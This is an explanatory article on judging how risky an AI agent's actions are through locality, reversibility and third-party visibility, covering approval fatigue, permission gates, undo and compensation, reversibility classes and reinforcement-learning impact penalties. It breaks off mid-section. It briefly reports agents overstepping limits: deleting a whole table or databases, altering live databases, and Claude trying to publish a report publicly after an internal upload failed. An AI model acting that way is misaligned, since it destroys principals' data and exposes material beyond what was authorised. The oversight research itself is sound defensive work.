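# Locality, reversibility and third-party visibility as separate measures of how risky an AI agent's action is

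## Why AI agents need rules for which actions to check

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as editing files, running programs, sending messages and changing settings on other machines. People cannot check every action, so anyone who deploys an agent has to decide which ones to check and how. Three properties of an action seem to matter for that decision: how far its effects reach, whether anyone can undo them, and whether outsiders see them.

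Definitions of an AI agent differ slightly. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counts any AI system with tools for taking actions as an agent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) also requires that the system plan its own steps, which excludes programs that only auto-complete code.

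The model acts through tool calls, which are structured requests that name a tool and its inputs (for example, delete this file, or send this text to that address). An ordinary program around the model carries out each request and returns the result as text, and the model then writes its next call. Some calls only read information. For oversight purposes, an action is a step that can change something outside the agent's own reasoning, such as a command, a file edit or a message. The agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

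When a chatbot gets something wrong, the user can notice the error and discard the answer before it affects anything outside the conversation, but an agent's mistake may already have changed something. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) point out in *Designing for Doubt* that an agent's errors also compound, because later steps build on an unverified guess from an earlier one, and the agent usually leaves no record of what it did not know when it went ahead. They cite a failure catalogued by Microsoft's AI Red Team, in which an agent told to "get rid of" one database record deletes the entire table.

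### The forms oversight can take

Oversight is any check on an action by a person or another system, before, during or after it. The main forms are these:

- Block the action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has "deny rules" that stop a listed action however much freedom the user has otherwise given the agent.
- Ask first. The software holds the action and shows a permission prompt, a message that describes the proposed step and waits for a yes or no. A rule that holds actions in this way is an approval gate, and a second AI model can sit at the gate in place of a person.
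- Delay it. The action waits for a fixed time so that someone can cancel it, or until a missing fact arrives. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose a pause of the second sort, which blocks the next tool call and names what the agent still needs.
- Review it afterwards. The action goes ahead and a person inspects the result.
- Log it. The system records the action, and perhaps nobody reads the record unless something goes wrong.

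A sandbox is a technical boundary that limits which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the Claude Code documentation, distinguishes it from permission modes, which control whether the agent asks before an action, while the sandbox limits what the action can reach once it runs. A tight enough sandbox would make most checking unnecessary, but many useful tasks need access to the network or the user's own machine, and allowing that access weakens the boundary.

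Developers combine several forms of oversight. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers and found them setting limits in advance, working out a plan with the agent, watching it live and reviewing its work at the end. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect the agent while it works, 52.3% that they check the result when it has finished, and 50.5% that they constrain it beforehand. Lasting logs of what the agent had done were wanted by 57.9%.

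### Why oversight has to be rationed

When an AI agent asks for approval before every action, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving, so the policy is less cautious than it looks. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue. Its coding agent, Claude Code, began fairly close to this policy, asking by default before it ran a command or modified a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users accept 93% of these prompts, and by August 2026 the company's figure had risen to 97%. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that users of the command-line version of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, approved 97.1% of requests in a sample week, even though Kiro asked before only 15.8% of tool calls.

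People who approve nearly every permission prompt may still be reading them, because most prompts are for harmless commands. An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives better evidence of inattention. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

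There are reasons to discount this result somewhat. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where none of their own files were at risk, and Anthropic published the result while arguing for replacing prompts with an automated reviewer. Each tester also saw only one swapped prompt, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people at different points in their sessions rather than tracking the same people over time. The low stakes don't readily explain the fall, though, because they applied both early and late in the sessions.

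In a survey of practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. Respondents probably overstated how careful they are.

Some users give up on approval prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and in 80 of them the user's setup approved actions automatically. These users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes the bare one-line command as the typical prompt in deployed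 products, so reading prompts more closely would be of limited help.

People still use their judgement when the question seems to deserve it. In Anthropic's August figures, users rejected 39% of plans and 3% of individual permission requests. A plan sets out what the agent intends to do, and the user accepts or rejects it as a whole. One reading is that people can evaluate a plan but not the fortieth request to run a test. Plans may also be wrong more often.

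If a reviewer's attention can run out, each question leaves less of it for later ones. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, imagines two guards for the same agent, one of which sends five actions a day to a human reviewer and the other five hundred. With the second guard, the reviewer is clicking out of habit by the three-hundredth harmless request and will treat a dangerous action late in the queue the same way, even though most people would call this guard safer.

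Turan simulates this with a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first *C* reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each additional review, down to a floor of 20%. The test set is 125 hand-labelled agent actions, weighted towards hard cases. With *C* at 25, sending every action to the reviewer lets 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending 64% of actions lets 42% of the dangerous ones through, the best the system can do. Nobody measured these percentages on people, and the shape of the result follows from the fatigue curve Turan assumed, as the paper acknowledges. The simulation still illustrates how asking tired reviewers about a safe action makes them more likely to miss a dangerous one.

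Reviewers may still become more lenient if they check actions afterward instead of beforehand. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code on GitHub over seven months. The share of reviews ending in approval rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of a reviewer's experience to 42.4% in the last, while line-by-line comments fell by 22%. The code may have improved over that period, which would make some of the leniency reasonable.

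Experienced users seem to limit their checking on their own. Anthropic's autonomy study found that new Claude Code users let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They had stopped approving each step and were stepping in when something looked wrong. That works for mistakes a person can catch in progress or repair later, but it does little for a single command that destroys something in a second.

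The same study offers some evidence that a selective rule could spare people most of the questions. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. The figure is rough because Claude classified each call separately, with little view of the surrounding system. It also covers only irreversibility, so it might well exclude a harmful public post that its author can delete.

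### The risk ladder and the three properties

The usual way to ration oversight is a risk ladder, which places every action on one scale and sets the amount of oversight by its position. Turan's set-up is the simplest form. A guard gives each action *a* a risk score *s(a)* between 0 and 100. If *s(a)* is below a threshold *θ*, the action runs. Otherwise it goes to a person. More thresholds allow more levels of oversight, so that the lowest-scoring actions get only a log entry, the next a later review, the next a prompt, and the highest a block.

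This approach is appealing because it is simple. There is one number to estimate and one threshold to set, and if reviewers have too much to check, someone can raise *θ*. To choose the threshold in a principled way, Turan assigns a penalty of 1 for an unnecessary question, 5 for letting through an action that needed approval and 50 for letting through one that the guard should have stopped, then looks for the threshold with the lowest average penalty.

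The score is less reliable than the system built around it. Turan had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. They agreed only moderately about the 125 actions, scoring 0.52 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. These reviewers were simulated, but real ones with different tolerances for risk probably wouldn't agree much more.

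A single scale also has to combine different kinds of harm into one number. For a comparison of real sessions, Anthropic graded harm from 0, for a fully reversible action confined to the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for a company-wide and irreversible one, such as leaking a company's entire source code. Reach and permanence both increase from 0 to 10, so these endpoints don't determine how to score an action that is high on one and low on the other.

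Locality is how narrowly an action's effects are confined, both in which systems they reach and in whose property or work they touch. Practitioners often speak of an action's blast radius, and a large blast radius means low locality. Reversibility is how fully the effects can be undone, who can undo them, how long that remains possible, and how much effort or money it takes. Third-party visibility is whether people or systems outside the principal's control can observe the action or its result. A third party is anyone other than the agent and its principal.

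Practitioners already weigh at least locality and reversibility. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 81.3% of respondents were more willing to grant a permission with a clearly bounded scope, and 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files. Salerno and colleagues suggest that a prompt should state whether the user can undo the action, because deleting something easy to restore is very different from permanently changing a system.

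Five examples pull the properties apart:

- A: edit a source file kept under version control.
- B: delete the only copy of research notes on the user's own disk.
- C: post a false accusation on a public issue tracker, deletable in one click.
- D: change a setting on a shared test server that nobody is watching and that can be set back.
- E: delete a company's live customer database with no backup.

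Version control is software that stores earlier versions of a file, and an issue tracker is a web page where people report and discuss problems with software. Agents have done or tried to do things similar to each of the five. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention deletions of local files and database erasures by the coding agent Replit. The incident log described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes attempts to alter the structure of a live database. Inside Anthropic, an automated reviewer stopped Claude from publishing a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed.

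A and E are easy to place on a ladder. One command restores the earlier version of the source file, and the edit doesn't affect anyone else's work, while the loss of the database is permanent and affects every customer. D is slightly harder to place because other people depend on the server, though restoring the setting takes almost no effort.

The risk of B and C is harder to judge. B is irreversible but local, since the research notes are gone for good but only the user who owned them loses anything. C is reversible but public. The accusation can be deleted with a click, but by then the person it names, or anyone else, may have read it. It isn't clear which action needs more checking, or whether "more" means the same thing for both.

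## Reversibility: what it takes to undo an action

Whether an action can be undone depends on things outside the action, such as whether anyone kept a backup and who can access it. This applies both to deleting the only copy of the research notes (example B), which looks irreversible, and to editing a source file under version control (example A), which looks reversible. Planning researchers have an exact definition of a reversible action, and database engineers have decades of experience with actions that don't meet it.

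### The definition from planning

Automated planning is the branch of AI that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. A state is a complete description of a small modelled world, such as where a truck is and which packages are in it. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it changes. Write γ(*s*, *a*) for the state that results from taking action *a* in state *s*. Chrpa, Faber and Morak (2021), in *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility*, count the action as reversible in *s* if there is some sequence of actions π for which

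γ(γ(*s*, *a*), π) = *s*

An action is reversible if the agent can follow it with a sequence of actions that restores every fact to what it was before. For example, suppose a truck drives from A to B on a one-way road. The truck can't turn round, but the drive is still reversible if other roads lead from B to C and from C to A. It is irreversible if no route leads back to A.

The sequence π may differ from one starting state to another. Uniform reversibility is stricter and requires one fixed sequence, called a reverse plan, that works from all the states under consideration. Eiter, Erdem and Faber (2008), in *Undoing the effects of action sequences*, developed reverse plans for an agent that reaches an unintended state and tries to undo the actions that led there. They point out that this differs from ordinary planning because the agent generally doesn't know which state it has to return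 to.

By the looser definition, deleting the research notes is arguably reversible, since some sequence of keystrokes would reproduce the text exactly, even though nobody knows which sequence once the notes are gone. The stricter definition rules this out, for a reason used in one of the proofs in *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2026). If two different starting states lead to the same later state, a fixed sequence of actions from there can return to at most one of them. Deletion merges states in this way, because a disk without the chemistry notes looks the same whatever the notes contained. With a backup, the states stay distinct after the deletion, and copying the backup to the original location restores the notes whatever they contained.

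Deciding whether an action is reversible can take a lot of computation. *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) shows that in general it is at least as hard as planning itself. For AI agents, a more basic obstacle is that nobody has a complete description of the states and actions of a laptop connected to the internet. Reinforcement learning researchers have tried estimating reversibility from experience instead.

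### Adding cost and uncertain outcomes

The planning definition gives a yes or a no, so an action that takes a month to undo counts the same as one that takes a second. It also assumes that each action has a single known outcome. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, drop that assumption and attach a cost to every step. They distinguish two kinds of reversal:

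- Weak reversal means that after every possible outcome, some way back exists, though it may not succeed. Its budget is the cost of the cheapest successful way back, taken for whichever outcome is most expensive to reverse.
- Strong reversal means that the agent has a policy that is sure to get back eventually. Its budget is the most that this policy could end up costing.

One example is a shopping agent for which every step costs 1, except that returning a shipped item costs 10. Adding an item to the cart has a strong budget of 1 because it takes one step to undo either outcome. If the addition works, the agent can remove the item, and if the item has become unavailable, the agent can search for it again.

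Placing the order is harder to reverse. Before the item ships, the agent can cancel, find the item again and put it back in the cart, which uses 3 units of the budget. After it ships, the agent has to return it first, which brings the total to 12, so the weak budget is 12. There is no finite strong budget, because the item may become unavailable each time the agent tries to put it back, and the agent might have to repeat the search any number of times.

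Canonaco and colleagues suggest asking a person before any action that lacks an acceptable strong budget. They tested their method on 1,871 actions from planning benchmarks. It found a finite strong budget for 383 actions and a guaranteed return with no limit on the cost for another 506. It showed that 158 were irreversible and couldn't classify 813. These proportions probably don't apply elsewhere, since 504 of the 506 actions with no cost limit come from a single benchmark domain. But even though the benchmarks are small worlds with complete descriptions, the method left over two fifths of the actions unclassified.

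In the shopping example, two of the 12 units come from putting an unwanted item back in the cart, because the definition requires restoring exactly the earlier state. But a customer who has returned a purchase wants the money back and probably doesn't care about the cart.

### Restoration and compensation

Restoration returns the affected state to exactly what it was. Much of what people loosely call undoing is compensation, a further action that makes up for an effect without erasing it, such as a refund.

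Database researchers have long made this distinction. A transaction is a group of changes that a database makes either completely or not at all. Gray (1981) explains in *The Transaction Concept* that the system can undo an unfinished transaction because each action that can be undone leaves a record of how to reverse it, though that record has to survive. Once the transaction is final, only another transaction can alter its effects. For example, if a company has underpaid someone, it pays the difference and both payments stay in the books. Gray also distinguishes "real" actions, such as a machine handing out cash, which the system can't undo.

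Restoration gets harder when a job takes a long time, because a long transaction blocks other users from the data it is changing. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting such a job into a series of shorter transactions, called a saga, so that other users' transactions can run in between. If the saga stops partway, the system runs compensating transactions to amend the completed part. By then, someone else may have used the intermediate results, so returning to the exact starting point may no longer be possible or desirable.

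An AI agent's session resembles a saga. Each tool call takes effect immediately while other people keep working, so a failure at the ninth step leaves eight completed steps that may need to be undone. Unlike a well-designed saga, the session usually doesn't have a compensating step prepared for each one.

Compensation varies widely in how well it substitutes for undoing an action. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) describes a range from traditional undo to special-purpose actions that make sense only for one application. *Enterprise Integration Patterns*, a reference work on connecting business software, gives the example of a letter already in the mail. The sender can't recall it but can phone the customer and ask them to ignore it.

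Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for developers of cloud software, warns that cancelling a flight may not bring a full refund, that a step meant to undo an earlier one can itself fail, and that sometimes only a person can sort out the result. It recommends identifying irreversible steps in advance and running them only after all critical checks have succeeded.

The guard for AI agents in *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives partial credit for compensation. It scores each tool call between 0 and 1. A call with an exact inverse scores close to 1, one that the agent can only compensate for loses points for whatever the compensation leaves behind, such as a cancellation fee, and an irreversible one scores 0. A sequence of calls gets the score of its weakest step, and the guard blocks anything below 0.80. People write the rules by hand, and Kang and colleagues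 describe the undo sequence the guard finds as a hypothesis about recovery rather than proof of it.

In tests with six models on simulated customer-service tasks, average task scores rose with the guard in 8 of 18 combinations of model and industry. Four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on airline tasks, on a scale of 0 to 1, but five of the six did worse on retail tasks. One likely reason for the lower scores is that customers often want something irreversible, and a guard that looks only at reversibility blocks it. Task scores don't measure how much harm the guard prevented.

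### What the word "reversible" leaves out

Reversible actions differ in who can undo them, how much effort or money that takes, and how long it remains possible. A user may be able to restore a file alone or may have to wait for an administrator, and most backup systems eventually delete old copies. Reversible actions also differ in how undoing them affects later work. Microsoft warns that restoring the original state can overwrite changes other people have made in the meantime.

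*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts AI agents' tool calls into five classes that account for most of these details. Each class describes a call that works as requested, in a stated environment and for a stated principal.

| Class | Name | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside the agent | Act alone |
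| R1 | Restorable | Writing back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further step, at a limited and knowable cost, that reaches a state the principal accepts | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Irreversible | Nothing would recall or make up for the effect | Never act alone |

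R3 also covers changes to access rights, passwords and the availability of a service. A call with several effects is classified by its worst one. Any tool that the classifier doesn't recognise gets R4.

R1 has the strictest requirements. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration:

1. Something has recorded the earlier state in full, either a version history or a copy made before the action.
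2. The principal can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A log of changes may satisfy the first condition, but it is useless for restoring the old values if the user does not have permission to write them back. The third condition concerns what people know rather than what a computer stores, so deleting the accusation in example C does not restore the earlier state once somebody has read it.

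Waghmare and Sufi used these classes to label 536 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to AI models. They put 333 tools in R0, 115 in R4 and 88 in the three classes in between. R4 therefore holds 21.5% of the tools, whereas 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible in Anthropic's autonomy study. That study measured calls rather than available tools, and agents may seldom call the tools in R4. Waghmare and Sufi also count any deliberate disclosure to outsiders as R4, even if the sender can delete the message.

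### Testing whether undo works

Waghmare and Sufi also carried out the undo procedures that some of their labels rely on, and checked what came back.

The first experiment compared three ways to undo an agent's edit to a text file, sometimes after a colleague had changed the same file. The first method restored the whole saved original, overwriting any later changes. The second restored it only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, used the saved original to remove the agent's changes while keeping everyone else's.

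| Colleague's later change | Restore the whole file | Restore only if untouched | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original returns | Original returns | Original returns |
| In another paragraph | Colleague's work is lost | Method stops, work is kept | Agent's edit goes, work is kept |
| On the same line | Colleague's work is lost | Method stops, work is kept | Method stops, work is kept |

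Each result held for all four versions of the file. In a fourth scenario, the software couldn't save a copy before the edit, so it treated the edit as R4 and withheld it. Each of the four scenarios was run 12 times, for a total of 48 runs. Restoring the whole file meets the planning definition in all three rows of the table, but in two of them it destroys a colleague's work.

The second experiment used six tools for Git, a version control program, and SQLite, a small database, in 16 scenarios with two texts each. Repeating all 32 runs gave identical results. Several of the undo procedures failed in ways that would be easy to miss:

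- Undoing a Git commit (a saved version) normally worked. When the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the files came back but the markers of the pending merge did not, so Git no longer treated the work as a merge.
- If a colleague had made a commit after the agent's, the same undo command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file did stay on the disk.
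- Creating a database table and then deleting it usually left no trace. If the table numbered its rows automatically, SQLite kept an empty internal table afterwards.
- If a colleague had added a row to the new table, deleting the table erased that row too. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a test that only compared before and after would have passed.

The leftover internal table seems harmless, and most users would accept it, so creating a table belongs in R2 rather than R1. Losing the colleague's row is more serious. A safer procedure checked for later changes before deleting anything and stopped when it found the row.

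One tool that Waghmare and Sufi had put in R4 changes database rows and commits each change before it returns, so the database's rollback command came too late to undo anything. Saving the old values first allowed a reverse update to restore the row, even after a colleague had changed a different row. When the colleague had changed the same row, the update left it alone.

The third experiment closed a browser tab that held an unsent draft, then reopened it. Chromium and Firefox were each tested on 46 cases and Safari on 20, with every case run twice. Plain text drafts came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, where the text box was empty. Formatted drafts in a rich text editor were lost in all three browsers. If the page had saved every keystroke to the browser's local storage, the full draft came back in all three. Safari ran on a normal desktop and the other two ran without a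 visible window, so the browser itself may not be the cause of the difference. Even so, the results also varied with the page, so "close tab" can't be assigned a single reversibility class.

These tests don't show how often undoing fails in practice, because Waghmare and Sufi wrote the test files themselves and chose cases to probe particular claims. The four versions of the text file differ only in character set and line endings, so the four successes are closer to one result than to four. The colleague's changes always came after the agent's, so the tests don't cover simultaneous changes, which are probably harder to handle. But a procedure that fails in a simple, controlled test can't be assumed to work in general, and these failures involve very ordinary commands.

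### How reliable the labels are

The class labels have weaker support than the experiments. Waghmare and Sufi drafted them with AI assistance, and Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools, leaving two unrated for lack of evidence. For 139 of the 148 ratings, Sufi approved an AI system's proposals in batches. Only 75 ratings matched the draft labels, while 67 were higher (more cautious) and six were lower.

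Sufi's ratings differ from the draft labels mostly in the middle of the scale. They matched 58 of the 68 labels in R0 and R4, but only 17 of the 80 in R1, R2 and R3. Of the 31 tools that the first draft had labeled R1, or restorable, Sufi left one there and moved the other 30 up. Under the suggested rules, the requirement for those 30 would change from "act, then notify" to at least "ask, or stay within an approved budget".

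According to Waghmare and Sufi, the differences include assumptions about whether outsiders would see the change, who could carry out the recovery, and whether to allow for a possible failure. These are largely details that can't be determined from a tool's name. Because there was only one reviewer, who could see the AI's suggestions, the match rate doesn't show whether independent people would agree, and Waghmare and Sufi don't treat it as a measure of accuracy. The match rate does suggest that labelling a tool once, for all users, works tolerably for harmless tools and plainly irreversible ones, but poorly for the rest.

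### Examples A and B again

In the simple case, the edit to the source file in example A meets all three conditions for R1. Version control holds the earlier file, the user can restore it, and no outsider has seen the new one. But version control stores only what someone has committed. If the user had uncommitted changes in the file, restoring the last commit would remove them along with the agent's edit. A copy of the file made just before the edit would avoid this. The class also changes if another program acts on the edit, for example by publishing every new version on a public website.

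Example B varies more. The agent's command to delete the notes can stay the same, letter for letter, while the class depends on the backup:

- With no backup, the deletion is R4.
- With a complete and current copy that the user can restore alone, it is R1.
- With a copy from last week, it is R2 if the user accepts losing a known and limited amount of work.
- With a copy that only the IT department can restore, it is R3.
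- With a copy that the backup service erases after 30 days, it is R1 for a month and R4 after that.

A permission prompt that shows only the command gives the user no way to tell these cases apart. The user may know about the backup but be wrong about whether it is complete.

The software around the agent can make a deletion easier to undo by copying the data first. Waghmare and Sufi let the software classify the deletion as R1 if it specifies what it will save, how to restore the copy and how long the copy will be kept, and confirms that the copy exists before the deletion runs. If the copy fails, the deletion goes back to R4. The R1 classification covers only the saved file, so if the agent has also emailed the notes to a stranger, having a copy doesn't undo that.

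## How reinforcement learning measures reversibility and impact

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent is in a state *s*, takes an action *a*, receives a number called a reward, and moves to a new state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward under a given policy. Later rewards usually count for less because a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The Q-value *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes *a* in state *s* and follows the policy afterwards.

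Researchers can use Q-values to estimate reversibility without a complete description of the world. If the only reward is for returning to the starting state, the Q-value of an action measures how well the agent can get back after taking it. Most of the research below dates from 2017 to 2022 and used simulated robots and small grid games. Two methods from 2026 apply related ideas to agents built on language models.

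### Training an agent to undo its own work

Every time a robot practises a task, someone has to put the scene back as it was. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained simulated robots to do this themselves. The agent has a forward policy, which earns reward for the task, and a reset policy, which earns reward for returning to the states where attempts normally begin. The two policies learn together:

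1. The forward policy proposes an action.
2. The agent looks up the reset policy's Q-value for that action. If a successful reset is worth 1 and a failed one 0, this is the estimated probability of getting back.
3. If the Q-value is below a threshold, the agent drops the action and the reset policy takes over.
4. Otherwise the action goes ahead, and at the end of the attempt the reset policy tries to return to the start.
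5. After a set number of failed resets in a row, the agent calls for a person to restore the scene.

This is an approval gate with a learned estimate in place of the reviewer. In a small grid game, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without lengthening the time to solve the task. On a simulated puck-pushing task, the agent eventually earned the same reward as with ordinary training, with half the manual resets. A simulated runner on a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets as with ordinary training and ended with a higher reward, probably because it spent less time stuck.

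The estimate is least reliable in unfamiliar states, so the agents compared the Q-values of 20 separately trained networks. With only one network, the puck-pushing agent failed to learn the task and still needed many manual resets. Eysenbach and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state, or a similar one, and needed rescuing. That is tolerable when the agent is pushing a puck, but not when it deletes the only copy of someone's research notes (example B), because the first mistake can't be undone. The method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, so breaking a wine glass counts the same as pushing a block out of reach.

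### Learning reversibility from the order of events

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, define the degree of reversibility of an action as the best chance any policy has of getting back to the original state within *K* steps:

φ(*s*, *a*) = max over policies of P(agent visits *s* again within *K* steps, given that it took *a* in *s*)

In a world without chance, φ is always 0 or 1, which matches the yes-or-no definition from planning apart from the limit on steps. Calculating φ directly would require searching through every policy, so they train a classifier on the easier task of predicting which of two observations from the same run came first. If the order is obvious, the change between them is probably hard to reverse. The order is obvious when a vase is whole in one observation and broken in the other, but not when a door is open in one and closed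 in the other.

To train the classifier, the software takes two observations at most *w* steps apart, shuffles them, and adjusts a neural network until it predicts the original order well. This requires no human labels. The score for an action is the estimated probability that the earlier state appears again after the later one. A change that the agent always undoes scores around one half, because the two states appear in both orders. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that the ideal score is at least half the probability that the agent's own policy returns to *s*, so a score near 0 means that the agent hardly ever goes back.

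If an agent habitually walks from the kitchen to the garden and stops there, the walk looks irreversible even if the agent could go back. To reduce this problem, the method assumes that the agent's behaviour keeps changing and stays partly random. If every action has at least probability ρ at every step, then an action that takes *K* steps to undo scores at least ρ^*K*/2.

This guarantee is very weak when an action takes many moves to undo. In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes around a warehouse, one of the paper's examples is a push that takes at least 17 moves to undo. With ρ at 0.05, the guaranteed score is about 4 × 10⁻²³, indistinguishable from 0. The trained classifier did much better than guaranteed, and its estimates in Sokoban closely matched the truth.

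An agent can use the score in two ways. It can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a change looks too hard to reverse, which still allows the change if the task's reward outweighs the penalty. Or it can reject actions drawn from its policy until one looks reversible enough. Grinsztajn and colleagues recommend rejection when safety is the priority.

They tested rejection on a grid where walking on grass spoils it. After the classifier had learned from random walks, the agent learned to reach the goal and never stepped on the grass during training, though it learned more slowly than an ordinary agent. On a pole-balancing task lasting up to 50,000 steps, a policy that chose actions at random kept the pole up seemingly indefinitely once the classifier filtered its choices. Two standard learning methods kept it up for at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. The classifier had trained on random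 runs that lasted 20 steps on average.

In both of these tasks, the irreversible outcome is also the bad one. In Sokoban, however, some levels require an irreversible move, such as pushing a box against a wall. Penalizing irreversible moves therefore suits the game better than banning them, and a standard agent with this penalty consistently solved all 1,000 levels in the test set.

Later work has tried to relax the method's fixed settings. *Learning to Undo* (2025) argues that the window *w* misses longer ways back and that a single threshold for every situation is too coarse. It replaces the classifier with a running estimate of how often the agent returns within *K* steps, and adds an explicit rollback step. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) proposes a benchmark that measures how reversibility affects learning without resets.

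### Asking a person for help

In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) rely on a person but try to use as little of that person's time as possible. They call a state irreversible if the agent can't return from it to its usual starting states, such as when a robot arm has knocked a mug off the table. The agent learns to recognise these states from the person's labels.

Once the agent is stuck, it stays stuck, so every state after the first irreversible one is also irreversible. The person can therefore find where the change happens without labelling each state separately, which would take far too long. They label the midpoint of the run, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the change, and so on. About 17 answers are enough to label a run of 100,000 steps.

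The agent trains a classifier on these labels and gives irreversible states a lower reward than any in the task. When the classifier's estimated probability that the current state is reversible falls below 0.5, the agent asks for a reset. In a simulated maze, 3,260 labels covered 200,000 states. On two simulated object-handling tasks, the agent needed 80 and 124 resets, or roughly one per 25,000 steps. *Leave no Trace* needed considerably more resets, as did the event-order classifier, to which Xie and colleagues added a similar rule for requesting them.

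The agent asks for help only after it judges that it is stuck, so this rule helps with recovery but doesn't work as an approval gate. A person can put the mug back on the table but can't restore notes that have no backup. The classifier also marked parts of the maze as irreversible when they were only irrelevant to the goal. Xie and colleagues see this as an advantage because it kept the agent on its route. An assistant that used the same classifier to decide when to interrupt its user would ask some unnecessary questions.

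The definition would also be hard to apply to a laptop. Even a new line in a system log prevents an exact return to the starting state, so almost every session would count as stuck within seconds. A useful measure has to distinguish changes like this from losses like that of the notes.

### Penalising side effects

A side effect is a change the agent causes that its stated goal did not ask for. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare an agent that breaks a vase by taking the shortest path across a room with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Both actions are irreversible, but only the vase is a side effect. A ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette too, so they use a penalty that a large enough task reward can outweigh:

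total reward = task reward − β × (distance between the current state and a baseline state)

The distance is an impact measure, a number for how much the agent has changed the world. The baseline is the state that the agent's results are compared with. β is the weight on the penalty.

One way to measure the distance is by how hard it would be to reach the baseline from the current state. Let reach(*x*, *y*) be the expected value of δ^*N* under the best policy, where *N* is the number of steps from *x* to *y*. It is 1 if the agent is already at *y* and 0 if it can never get there. The penalty is then 1 − reach(*s*, *b*), where *s* is the current state and *b* is the baseline. This penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the baseline is out of reach. If breaking one vase does that, the penalty is the same for breaking a hundred, so the agent has no reason to spare the rest after breaking the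 first.

Relative reachability instead asks how many states the agent can no longer reach, averaged over the set *S* of all states:

RR(*s*; *b*) = (1/|*S*|) Σₓ max(reach(*b*, *x*) − reach(*s*, *x*), 0)

Suppose a world contains only three vases, each whole or broken, and the agent can break them but not mend them. With all three whole, the agent can reach all eight possible states. Breaking one leaves four within reach, so without discounting the penalty is (8 − 4)/8 = 0.5. Breaking the second raises it to 0.75, and breaking the third to 0.875. The penalty grows with the damage, but each broken vase adds half as much as the one before, and a hundredth would add almost nothing.

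Krakovna and colleagues tested both distances on a grid where a box blocks the agent's way. Pushing the box down is quicker but traps it in a corner, while pushing it right takes longer but leaves it movable. After either push, the agent cannot return exactly to the starting state, because it ends up on the other side of the box. Agents with the simple penalty therefore took the quicker route and trapped the box, while agents with relative reachability took the longer one.

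### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the list of states with a list of goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals as well as its main one. For each auxiliary goal *i*, *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is how well the agent could do at that goal if it took *a* now and pursued the goal from then on. The penalty adds up the differences from doing nothing, written ∅:

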